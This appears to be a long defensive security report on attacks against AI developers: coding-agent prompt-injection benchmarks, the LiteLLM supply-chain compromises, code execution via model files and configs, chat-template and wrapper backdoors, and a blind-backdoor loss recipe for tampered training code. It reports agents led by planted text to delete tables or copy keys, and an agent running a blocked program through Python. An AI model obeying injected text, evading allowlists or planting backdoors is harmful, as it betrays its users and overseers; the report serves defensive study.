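Each row uses different tasks and attacks, so the table can't be used to rank the protections. The list of forbidden commands did well partly because the attacks involved a few recognizable actions, such as deleting a table or copying a signing key. It even raised utility, since some reports were acceptable only if they did not contain the copied key. The loss of utility in untrusted projects came entirely from Gemini CLI, which would not start.

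The filter may have performed poorly because it searched tool output for explicit injection phrases and added warnings, while the text planted in the attacks described ordinary working steps. The comparison included only one agent, so the result is weak evidence about filters in general.

Developers also have to know that a protection exists and turn it on. In a wider survey of 40 coding agents, Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 protections or related settings, and 109 of them were off by default. For the closed-source agents, the available evidence left more than half of the entries unresolved.

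### Approval prompts or restricted permissions

An approval prompt lets someone judge an action before the agent performs it. The benchmark used a language model as the reviewer, so it didn't measure how well people do this. A developer may know that nobody should delete a particular queue, but may also approve the fiftieth request of the afternoon without reading it.

Even with the same reviewing model, results differed between agents. Attacks passed 81.7% of their checks in Codex CLI and none in Qwen Code, but Qwen Code's utility fell to 50%. Gemini CLI did well on both measures, with 3.3% attack success and 94.6% utility. The programs probably differ in which actions they submit for approval and how they describe them, and a prompt can't stop an action that the program never submits.

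Restricted permissions work even if nobody recognizes the attack, but they can also block legitimate work that needs the same access. In one task, Claude Code had to install packages from a registry, and the installation also sent data to the attacker. Network isolation stopped both the installation and the data transfer. A laboratory could allow connections only to its package mirror, which would make some of this work possible again while still blocking the attacker's server.

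A restriction also has to cover every way of performing the forbidden action. When Qwen Code's list of permitted commands blocked a malicious checking program, the agent ran it through Python, which was on the list. Limits on file locations stopped every measured attack in Codex CLI and gptme, but attacks on Claude Code succeeded 97.5% of the time with or without them. A laboratory should therefore attack its own configuration before relying on it, and repeat the test when the agent's tools or permissions change.

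For routine work, developers should rely more on restrictions than on approval prompts, and the strongest restrictions are outside the agent's own software. The altered Claude Code extension ran without asking the agent for permission, and anyone with an OpenClaw token could change the gateway's rules on tool use. As with a debugger, a separate account without access to release keys would have limited both attackers. Approval is more useful for rare actions, such as publishing a package or deleting a checkpoint, when a colleague has time to read the request and no fixed rule can separate legitimate requests from harmful ones.

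## Malicious releases of packages that AI developers install

Code in an ordinary software library runs with the permissions of whatever program loads it, without the list of permitted commands that can limit a coding agent. Anyone who can publish a new version of a popular library can therefore run code on many machines, probably including some at AI laboratories. Attackers did this twice in 2026 with LiteLLM, the model gateway. Its developers had fixed the weaknesses behind the first attack, but the second attacker published a malicious release by a different route.

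### When a package's code runs

Python developers often install packages with pip, a program that downloads an archive from PyPI and puts its files in a folder where Python looks for libraries. Pip only copies the files if the archive contains a finished package, but if it contains source code that must be built, pip runs the package's build script. The publisher's code can then run during installation, as it did in the Axios attack on npm.

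The rest of the library normally does nothing until a program imports it, that is, loads it to use its functions. Python then runs the code in the imported files. A developer who installed a malicious library but never imported it might therefore escape harm.

Startup hooks remove this protection. Whenever Python starts, it checks the library folder for files whose names end in ".pth". These files are meant to list more folders to search, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import", and an attacker can fit a whole program on such a line. Python also runs a file called sitecustomize.py, intended for an administrator's local settings, if it exists.

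A hook runs whenever a program starts Python in the same environment, which is a Python installation with its own set of libraries. On a researcher's machine, that program could be a notebook, a training script or an evaluation harness. The hook can read any files and credentials that the program can read, even if the program doesn't use the malicious library.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

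The first attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically in their release pipelines. According to Akamai, the attackers stole an access token by exploiting a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository. The workflow used a trigger called pull_request_target, which starts a job when someone proposes a change to the code. The job runs with the project's permissions, so it can expose the project's secrets if it processes text or code from an outsider.

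About three weeks later, on March 19, 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP published a poisoned Trivy release, v0.69.4. It also altered nearly all the version tags of Trivy's ready-made pipeline step. Akamai counts 76 of 77 tags, while BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* counts 75 of 76. Pipelines that requested an older version by an altered tag received the attackers' code.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran the Trivy scanner without pinning its version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held long-lasting credentials for publishing to PyPI and the container registries. Trivy could therefore read those credentials as well as the code it needed to scan. The attackers took the PyPI token and uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's code repository. Dholakia and Jaff,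 who run the company, found no malicious code in the repository's main branch, so a developer who reviewed the public source code before installing the package would have seen nothing wrong.

Version 1.82.7 of litellm appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and version 1.82.8 followed soon after. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the malware in 1.82.7 was in the file for the gateway's server, so it ran only when a program imported that file, and that 1.82.8 added a startup hook, litellm_init.pth.

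The malware searched for the following data:

- SSH keys
- credentials for the Amazon and Microsoft clouds and for Kubernetes, which manages containers on a cluster
- settings files for Git and npm, which may contain tokens for changing code or publishing packages
- histories of typed commands, in which developers sometimes leave passwords
- database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets

It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, a domain made to look like LiteLLM's own.

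Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the malware in LiteLLM, which he had not chosen to install. According to HackerNoon, his Cursor editor had fetched the package through an MCP plugin. A bug then made the malware start new processes until the machine crashed, probably because each new Python process ran the startup hook again.

A bug in the attackers' code probably shortened the March attack, but Trend Micro probably goes too far in arguing that nobody would have noticed the theft if the code had been better. In October, an outside researcher reported the second malicious release 27 minutes after it appeared, and no account of that discovery mentions a crash.

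### How long the March releases were available

Published accounts of how long the exposure lasted differ by several hours. Dholakia and Jaff put it at about 40 minutes, while Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* puts it at about 5.5 hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI stops offering a package to installers.

PyPI's figure is the most reliable because it comes from the registry's own records. PyPI received the first report of malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to quarantine the package, so the window can't have been 40 minutes. Xygeni counted until about 16:00 UTC, when LiteLLM and PyPI deleted the files, but the quarantine had already stopped normal installations. LiteLLM gives the publication time as 10:39 UTC, which means the window closed at about 13:11 UTC.

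During that time, installers downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, by PyPI's count. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives a lower figure of over 40,000 for "a compromised version", which may refer to only one of the two versions. Both figures count downloads rather than victims, and an automated pipeline may download the same package many times a day.

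PyPI compared the downloads with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute and concluded that 40–50% of installations took the newest version. The others had fixed the version in advance. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package with a hash of its contents, so the installer can reject a file that has changed. LiteLLM said that the March attack did not affect its official container image because the image used fixed versions.

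A laboratory with a package mirror also has to check when the mirror stopped supplying the malicious version. If the mirror copied that version before the quarantine, it may have continued to supply it to internal machines afterwards.

### The victims and the arrests

In August, the security company CloudSEK reported that the March attack had collected cloud keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organizations (Krebs, 2026, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*). TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* lists Cisco, Samsung, Amazon Web Services and the London Stock Exchange Group among the victims, and gives CloudSEK's count of 434,000 affected build and release pipelines. A second company, Hudson Rock, supported the findings the next day.

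An organization's presence in the stolen data shows that it lost a secret, but not that anyone used the secret to break in. But the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys nearly five months after the attack and found that they still worked, even though the affected organization insisted it had replaced them.

Police estimates are hard to reconcile with CloudSEK's. iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* reports that investigators think the group's campaign may have compromised more than 1,000 organizations and enabled the theft of over 500,000 credentials. The police estimate covers more attacks than the one on LiteLLM but counts fewer organizations than CloudSEK's. Both are minimum figures, and the investigators may have required stronger evidence before counting an organization.

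On August 26, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offenses (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The police allege that both were principal participants in TeamPCP and were paid in cryptocurrency.

The arrests may not end such attacks. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told Krebs that TeamPCP was a "peer community" of skilled individuals rather than a structured gang. The group had used a worm called Shai-Hulud, which spreads by adding malicious code to the packages of developers whose credentials the attackers have stolen. The source code of the worm's third version appeared online in May 2026, so others can use it too. TeamPCP then offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency for the largest attack with the worm, measured by downloads of the compromised packages.

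### The October compromise

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack on LiteLLM to a configuration file that the company placed in a public repository by mistake on May 27. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which coding agents propose changes to LiteLLM's code. Staff quickly noticed the error, overwrote the change and identified the exposed keys they needed to revoke. However, they never revoked the master key, so it still worked for anyone who had copied it.

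The platform needed a GitHub token to submit the agents' changes. LiteLLM gave it an unrestricted token from the account of the GitHub organization's owner, though it could have created an automated account with narrow permissions. GitHub treats such a token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it skipped the extra confirmation it normally requires before sensitive changes.

On October 10, the attacker entered the platform with the master key and took the owner's token. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker created temporary branches, or separate lines of changes, in LiteLLM's repositories that evening and used them to run pipeline jobs that sent stored secrets to an outside address. The secrets included GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with permission to maintain the code. Minutes after the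 jobs ran, the attacker deleted the records of them. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to model providers.

To publish malware under LiteLLM's name, the attacker had to make the release pipeline build from a different source. They had prepared a copy of the genuine "BerriAI" repository under the name "Berri-AI". They first tried to get the change through normal review, but LiteLLM tightly restricted who could approve changes to the release repository, so they used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions.

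A release also needed approval, normally from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that it could publish more often, and any engineer could now approve a release that another engineer had started. The attacker had tokens for two engineers and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

Jensen and Wang and The Hacker News give the following times for October 21:

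| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker turns off the restrictions and changes the pipeline's source |
| 11:39–11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the corresponding container images |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
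| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines version 1.107.0 |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the container images or pointing their tags to clean ones |

The package was available for about 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the container images for about 2 hours and 34 minutes. It was early morning in California, and LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to the container registry.

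Version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM contained two startup hooks, a ".pth" file that stole credentials and a sitecustomize.py file that installed a backdoor (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). Judging by the published lists, the credential stealer took more from AI tools than the March version had. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it took tokens for AI development tools, passwords saved in browsers, and the model providers' keys from the gateway's own database. On cloud machines, it also requested temporary credentials from the metadata service.

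Martin reports that the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the release, which Wiz estimated was downloaded about 49,000 times. The tests checked which AI models each account could use. Criminals who do this typically run models at the victim's expense, a practice called LLMjacking. The attacker's earlier search for provider keys inside LiteLLM is consistent with that aim. As of October 26, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

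### Why the repairs after March did not prevent it

After March, LiteLLM replaced its keys, pinned many build tools to specific versions and removed roughly 6,000 old branches. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes a new pipeline that ran security scans in isolation and kept the release process in a separate repository. LiteLLM also adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts a package from an identified release pipeline without a stored password or token. It made its container release tags immutable, so nobody could later point them to different files.

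These measures addressed the March attack well. A compromised scanner would no longer have run in the same environment as the release process, and it would have had no long-lasting PyPI token to steal. But the October attacker did not need a token. With the owner's account, the attacker could change what the genuine pipeline built, and PyPI accepted the result because it came from that pipeline. The pipeline also signed the malicious release, but a valid signature shows only who signed a file. Immutable tags did not help either, because 1.107.0 was a new release and general tags such as "latest" are supposed to move.

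LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malware. To explain how this happened, Jensen and Wang stress the unrevoked master key and the owner's unrestricted token. They give less weight to the relaxed approval rule, since an owner could have relaxed or removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens because actions taken with them would look more ordinary in the logs.

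In its first notice, LiteLLM said that the attacker needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The later analysis undermines this claim, because the owner's token could switch off both the branch restrictions and the approval rule. Two-person approval gives little protection if one account can switch it off and nobody checks whether it is still on.

The restrictions blocked the attacker's first attempt to change the release repository and forced a more conspicuous one. The attacker began overriding the restrictions about an hour and a half before the malicious package appeared. LiteLLM might have stopped the release if it had had an alarm for such changes and someone awake to respond.

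After the October attack, LiteLLM temporarily removed every member from its GitHub organization except one trusted account. It also began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those the attacker had probably not reached. On October 23 it replaced the key it used to sign container images, and on November 15 it announced keyless signing, in which the pipeline obtains a short-lived certificate for each signature, so there is no permanent signing key to steal.

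Revoking the tokens addresses how the attacker got in. Keyless signing is useful but would not have stopped the October release, because the attacker used the real pipeline to sign it. A future attacker with an owner's token could do the same unless LiteLLM also prevents any single owner from changing the release process alone.

### Earlier attacks and the May 2026 campaign

Attackers had reached AI developers through PyPI before. PyTorch's preview builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch supplied from its own package index. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed that one instead. The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys and other files. The attacker needed only an unclaimed name on the public registry and had not stolen any credentials from PyTorch.

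The attack on Ultralytics, a computer vision library, more closely resembled those of 2026. In December 2024, an attacker hid commands in a branch name and used the pull_request_target trigger to make the project's GitHub workflow run them. The project then published releases that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. According to PyPI's analysis, a second set of malicious releases was uploaded with a PyPI token that the project had not revoked. Fifteen months later, attackers used the same trigger to get into Trivy.

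On May 11, 2026, the security company Aikido discovered a campaign that had published malicious versions of over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the library that Python programs use to send requests to the French AI company Mistral. According to LiteLLM's notice about the attack, the malware ran when a program imported the library. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of through the library. Researchers called the campaign "Mini Shai-Hulud" after TeamPCP's worm, but the name alone is weak evidence of who carried it out.

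### How one theft leads to the next

In most of these attacks, an attacker steals a credential, uses it to alter a release, and collects more credentials from the people who install that release. Some of those people maintain other packages, so the attacker can repeat the process with those packages. PyPI's report on the March attack says the cycle continues as long as it keeps producing credentials.

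Datadog Security Labs traces the March campaign from Trivy through npm, Aqua's internal GitHub repositories and the security company Checkmarx to LiteLLM. Three days later, the campaign reached telnyx, a Python library for telephone services. PyPI quarantined telnyx 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload, a longer delay than for LiteLLM, even though reports from trusted users triggered the quarantine automatically. Krebs reports that in May, TeamPCP claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's code repositories after a GitHub developer installed an extension containing the group's malware.

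The sequence depends on stolen credentials still working. A laboratory that finds a malicious version on one of its machines therefore has to replace every credential the machine could reach, and Datadog recommends doing this for any machine that installed the March releases. This takes more work than removing the package, and it is easy to miss a key, as LiteLLM did in May. Removing the package may also leave behind other malware it installed, so Datadog advises checking for lasting changes to the machine and unusual activity on the cluster.

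The known losses from the two LiteLLM attacks are mainly passwords, keys and tokens. Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI reports that the attackers altered a customer's model or evaluation, and the victims' data that CloudSEK examined concerns stolen secrets, but this is only weak evidence that no model or evaluation was altered. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the October backdoor could load further code. A startup hook in a shared Python environment would also run inside a training script or a grader, so a laboratory that had installed the release in such an environment would need to check its checkpoints and scores as well as replace any stolen keys.

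## Model files, datasets and settings that run code when loaded

A laboratory that has secured its packages still downloads other people's models and datasets to fine-tune, compare or test. Some of these files contain instructions that the loading program carries out, although researchers tend to treat the files as data. Malicious instructions have the same access to keys and results as a malicious library.

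### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Serialization means saving a program's objects to a file so that a program can rebuild them later. Python's built-in format for this is pickle. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. Some instructions create simple values, such as numbers, while others import a function by name and call it, because complex objects often need a function to rebuild them. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the file can name almost any function, including one that runs shell commands. An attacker's command therefore runs during loading, before the researcher has a model to inspect.

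A model's weights don't need this flexibility, because they are just tensors, or arrays of numbers. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores the numbers with a short description of their names, types and shapes, and has no instruction for calling a function.

Pickle is still common. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and about 44.9% contained a pickle model. Some repositories offer safetensors but keep the old pickle copy. People who fine-tune a model released in safetensors sometimes add a pickle file containing their training settings.

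### Checkpoints

PyTorch's loading function has a setting, weights_only, that lets a pickle file call only a short list of permitted functions. According to Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*, the researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could still run code with this setting on, although PyTorch's documentation had described it as safe. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 in its *CVE-2025-32434* (2025). The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

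The setting also has to be on, and Flair, a library for analyzing text, turns it off when loading its language models, so a malicious model file can run code. HiddenLayer's *Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026) scores this flaw, CVE-2026-3071, at 8.4. The security company emailed Flair's developers in December 2025 and February 2026, and had recorded no reply when it published the flaw on February 26.

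Flair's developers turned the setting off because their models call functions that are not on PyTorch's list. None of the 18 Flair models that Kellas and colleagues tested would load with the setting on. Flair 0.15.0 and 0.15.1 contain a second unsafe loader, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-76843* (2026), which calls pickle directly and so bypasses PyTorch's setting.

### Datasets

Even a plain text table can run code when loaded if the program reading it executes the table's contents. Autolabel, which uses language models to label data, accepts tables in CSV format. If a label was in square brackets, Autolabel treated it as a list and passed it to eval, a Python function that runs text as code. It checked whether the result was a list only after the code had run. HiddenLayer's *Eval on CSV data allows arbitrary code execution in the MLCTaskValidate class* (2024) demonstrates the flaw with a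 label that contains a Python command. Python's ast.literal_eval function is safer because it accepts only plain values such as lists and numbers.

Restricting eval is harder than replacing it. LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, has an experimental function, safe_eval, that runs code written by a model but allows only nine libraries. One of them, pandas, can load a pickle file from a web address. HiddenLayer's *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024) describes a table with a prompt injection in a column name. The model reads the name and writes the command to load the attacker's file, and safe_eval permits it. LlamaIndex's developers replied that they had clearly marked the package as experimental and told users to take precautions, but the word "safe" in the function's name may still lead users to expect more protection.

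Some datasets come with their own loading code. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that ran code through its loading code and a template in its configuration, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### Custom model code

Hugging Face's Transformers library contains code for many model designs. If a model has a new design, its repository can include Python files, and an entry in its configuration file, config.json, specifies which ones to import. Transformers imports them only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting.

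Attackers publish models of this kind. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found credential stealers disguised as models on November 24. An AI agent had built them, and its first test exposed the agent's own keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

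Leaving the setting off has not always prevented custom code from running. vLLM, a program that runs models on servers, had the same fault three times:

- GitLab's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025) describes a part of vLLM that fetched and ran code named in a model's configuration even if the user had refused it.
- GitLab's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) describes custom code that ran when the server started, because vLLM did not check the setting.
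- After the developers had fixed both, two model files in vLLM still had the permission written into them as "True", which overrode the user's choice, according to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59*.

When the Transformers library loaded one type of model, LightGlue, it checked the downloaded configuration file for permission to run the model's code, so an attacker who wrote that file could grant the permission. GitLab lists machines that evaluate models among those at risk.

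Such faults can arise when one part of a program checks the permission and another loads the code. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators and similar models, downloaded and checked the configuration, then requested the files separately. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an attacker could change the repository between the two requests, a gap of about 0.3 seconds. Another flaw bypassed the check when the user loaded a copy already on disk. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the step that loads the code, which is a better place because every route passes through it.

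### Configuration values

A configuration file can also cause code to run even when the model's repository contains no custom code. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Transformers, to how the library read config.json. Transformers copied every value in the file into its own settings, including settings meant only for internal use. One of these internal settings selected the code for attention, the operation by which a language model relates the parts of a text to each other. If its value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, Transformers downloaded the Python package there and imported it, even with trust_remote_code off.

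The library's developers had partly foreseen the danger. Their code removed the internal setting when saving a configuration, but not when reading one. Storing the weights in safetensors would not have prevented the attack, because it used the configuration file stored next to them.

Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw in March 2026, about six months after the flaw appeared. Pluto counts 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in that time, but the attack also required an optional package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads. The smaller number is a better guide to how many installations were exposed. Pluto argues that the installations with kernels were the most valuable targets, since the package is common on machines with GPUs. Pluto demonstrated the attack but did not report anyone using it.

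### What file scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded models for malicious content. A static scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and usually checks the functions they name against a list of dangerous ones. A dynamic scanner loads the file in a restricted environment and watches what it does. Both can miss an attack that their developers did not anticipate.

Two studies measured how often this happens. Kellas and colleagues used 84 malicious models, some real and some synthetic, and 252 harmless ones. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) created 3,000 malicious models with three new evasion methods and compared them with 3,000 popular models they presumed harmless. The table also includes two restricted loaders, which block forbidden functions during loading instead of checking the file beforehand.

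| Tool | Type | Malicious models missed, 2025 | Harmless models rejected, 2025 | Malicious models missed, 2026 | Harmless models rejected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Static scanner | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Static scanner | 10.7% | 6.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Fickling | Static scanner | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 94.5% |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic scanner | 47.6% | 0% | 10.6% | 0% |
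| PyTorch's weights_only | Restricted loader | 0% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0% | 20.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

ModelScan missed nine malicious models in the first study. Five called dangerous functions that were not on its list, and three loaded the harmful part from elsewhere while running. The ninth contained several "stop" instructions, and ModelScan stopped reading at the first. In the second study it missed every attack, because the attacks used libraries outside its list or replaced a function that scanners treat as safe. Fickling caught every attack, but this is of little practical use because it also rejected nearly every harmless model.

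ModelTracer looks for actions such as starting a program or opening a network connection, and it did not flag models that only read or wrote files. It probably did better in the second study because many of that study's attacks ran shell commands or opened connections. Neither study estimates what share of real malicious models a scanner would miss, since the results depend heavily on the attacks chosen.

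All of weights_only's misses in the second study came from one method, which requires the victim to install a tampered package that replaces a permitted function. An attacker who can get a package installed may already be able to run code through a startup hook, as in the LiteLLM attacks. The 32% is therefore weaker evidence against restricted loading than it appears. The method does show that a model may be harmless on one machine but dangerous on another with different packages.

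### Templates and wrappers that change a model's behavior

Some files can change a model's behavior without running commands on the machine. A chat template is a small program, usually written in Jinja2, that arranges the user's messages and the developer's instructions into the form the model learned in training. In a properly restricted environment it can't open files or start other programs, but it controls what the model reads. GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own hardware, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

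Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to models' chat templates. If the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase, the template inserted a hidden instruction before the developer's own instructions. They tested this on 18 models from seven families. When the phrase was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. They measured no loss in performance without the phrase, so tests that omitted it would not have revealed the backdoor. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files.

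Criminals have begun to use templates as well. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of GGUF files, then changed the template so that the model would print the command to unpack it. A person or a coding agent would still have to run that command, so the number of downloads is not the number of victims, despite the title.

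A wrapper can alter the model's answer after the model has produced it. In August 2026, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested an attack divided between a wrapper and a settings file. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the settings file contains two hashes. The wrapper changes the answer only if both of these conditions hold:

1. A hash of the marker, computed with a secret key, matches the first stored hash.
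2. A hash of the wrapper's own text, ignoring comments and spacing, matches the second.

Splitting the attack between two files makes it harder to find, because neither file contains a readable trigger. The second condition also turns the attack off if anyone edits the wrapper's logic. A careful reviewer might still notice code that rewrites answers.

The experiment covered 15 language and vision-language models in 75 combinations of model and test condition. The changes were harmless, such as adding a banner to the answer. The two-part condition worked as designed every time, as expected of deterministic code. In the main test of five models, the change appeared in 91–100% of final answers. Scores on classification, reasoning and visual questions moved by less than two percentage points, so such benchmarks would probably not reveal the tampering.

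The researchers then tried four defenses: a scanner for the settings, a scanner for the wrapper, a filter for suspicious output, and signatures covering the weights but not the wrapper or settings. The change still appeared in 68–82% of answers. These percentages are weak evidence of how much each defense helps, because signing the weights reduced the attack's success even though the attack doesn't alter the weights. Signing the wrapper and settings too would block the attack, if the signer had a clean copy.

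The secret key for this version of the attack is not in the published files, so someone has to supply it to the running system. An insider could do that more easily than a stranger who uploads a model. A simpler wrapper would not need a key, but a reviewer could find its trigger more easily.

### A procedure for loading outside files

A laboratory should first download one fixed version of the model or dataset to a separate storage area and record a hash of every file. This prevents the publisher from changing the files between the check and the load, as in the Diffusers attack. If the original developer publishes hashes, staff should compare them with the recorded ones, although a match does not show that the files are harmless.

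Next, staff should convert any pickle weights to safetensors in an isolated process with no credentials or network access, then discard the process. Conversion loads the pickle file, so malicious code in it may run and could write different weights into the new file. Conversion therefore protects machines that later load the new file from that code, but it does not show that the weights are the ones the developer released.

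The laboratory should then hash the converted weights together with the configuration, template and wrapper, and let other machines load only this approved set. It could also keep a list of the templates it has reviewed, since many model files share the same one. Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates.

Custom code should be off by default, and the approved copy should contain no unreviewed Python files. According to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's custom code to disk before asking for consent, even with the setting off, although they did not run it. The loading process should also have no internet access, which would have stopped the config.json attack because it had to download its code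 from another repository.

Some models will need an exception. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 15.4% contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject. Their own loader, PickleBall, identifies the functions a library's models need and permits only those. It loaded 17 of the 18 Flair models and blocked every malicious model in the test, though an attacker might still find a harmful combination of permitted functions.

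For each exception, the laboratory should record the file's hash, the library version, the permitted code, the reason and the person who approved it. It should run the model on an isolated machine every time, because the model's code may run again at each load. If the file or the library changes, someone should review the exception again.

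## How a tampered tool can change a trained model

An attacker who changes the training software can alter the resulting model even if the laboratory starts from an approved model file and clean data. Startup hooks like those in the malicious LiteLLM releases could let an attacker make such changes. It is harder to produce a chosen behavior without affecting anything the staff measure.

### Where software touches learning

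Training repeats a cycle. A data loader selects a batch of examples, and the model produces an answer to each. The loss function compares those answers with the correct ones and returns a number, the loss, which is higher when the answers are worse. The training framework then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

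In reinforcement learning, which laboratories use for tasks such as programming, there may be no correct answer to compare with the model's. A reward calculation scores what the model did, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The cluster saves checkpoints during training. Before deployment, a compiler may translate the finished model into a program optimized for particular hardware.

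| Step | What a small change could do | Check that might notice it | How the change could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loading | Reorder the examples or leave some out | A log of the examples in each batch | Staff check only the dataset's hash, which stays the same |
| Loss calculation | Teach a hidden behavior along with the intended task | Code review, or a test that compares the loss with a known value | The test checks only the format of the result |
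| Reward calculation | Reward wrong answers, or judge the wrong part of the output | People reading a sample of high-scoring answers | The behavior is rare, or the model stops mentioning it |
| Optimizer | Make some updates too large or skip them | The loss curve, or a comparison with a second implementation | A small bias looks like normal variation |
| Checkpoint storage | Substitute other weights or restore an older version | A hash recorded when the cluster writes the file | The attacker changes the weights before the hash exists |
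| Compilation | Add code that responds to a secret signal | A comparison of answers before and after compilation | The test inputs don't contain the signal |

The entries for rewards, optimizers and checkpoint storage are based on what that software does, not on published attacks. Loading a checkpoint saved in an unsafe format can also run commands, which is a separate danger from a change in the weights.

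A tampered data loader can change a trained model even when every example in the dataset is genuine, because each batch moves the weights a little and the order of the batches affects the result. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compares several earlier attacks, including one that only reordered the training data. That attack made models respond to the attacker's signal 45% of the time on average, with results from 16% to 91%, and on average it did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Attacks on other steps have been much more reliable.

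### A second loss for a hidden behavior

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an attacker could plant one by changing only the code that calculates the loss. The paper calls the attack "blind" because the attacker, who knew the model's task and the general kind of data, never saw the training data, the running code or the finished model.

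The altered code does the following with a batch of examples:

1. It calculates the ordinary loss, L(task).
2. It copies examples from the batch, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the answers that the attacker wants.
3. It calculates a second loss, L(hidden), from the model's answers to these copies.
4. It combines the two and returns the result in place of the ordinary loss:

L = a × L(task) + b × L(hidden)

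The rest of the training software works normally. By reducing the number it receives, it teaches the model both behaviors. The dataset files never change, because the altered examples exist only in memory.

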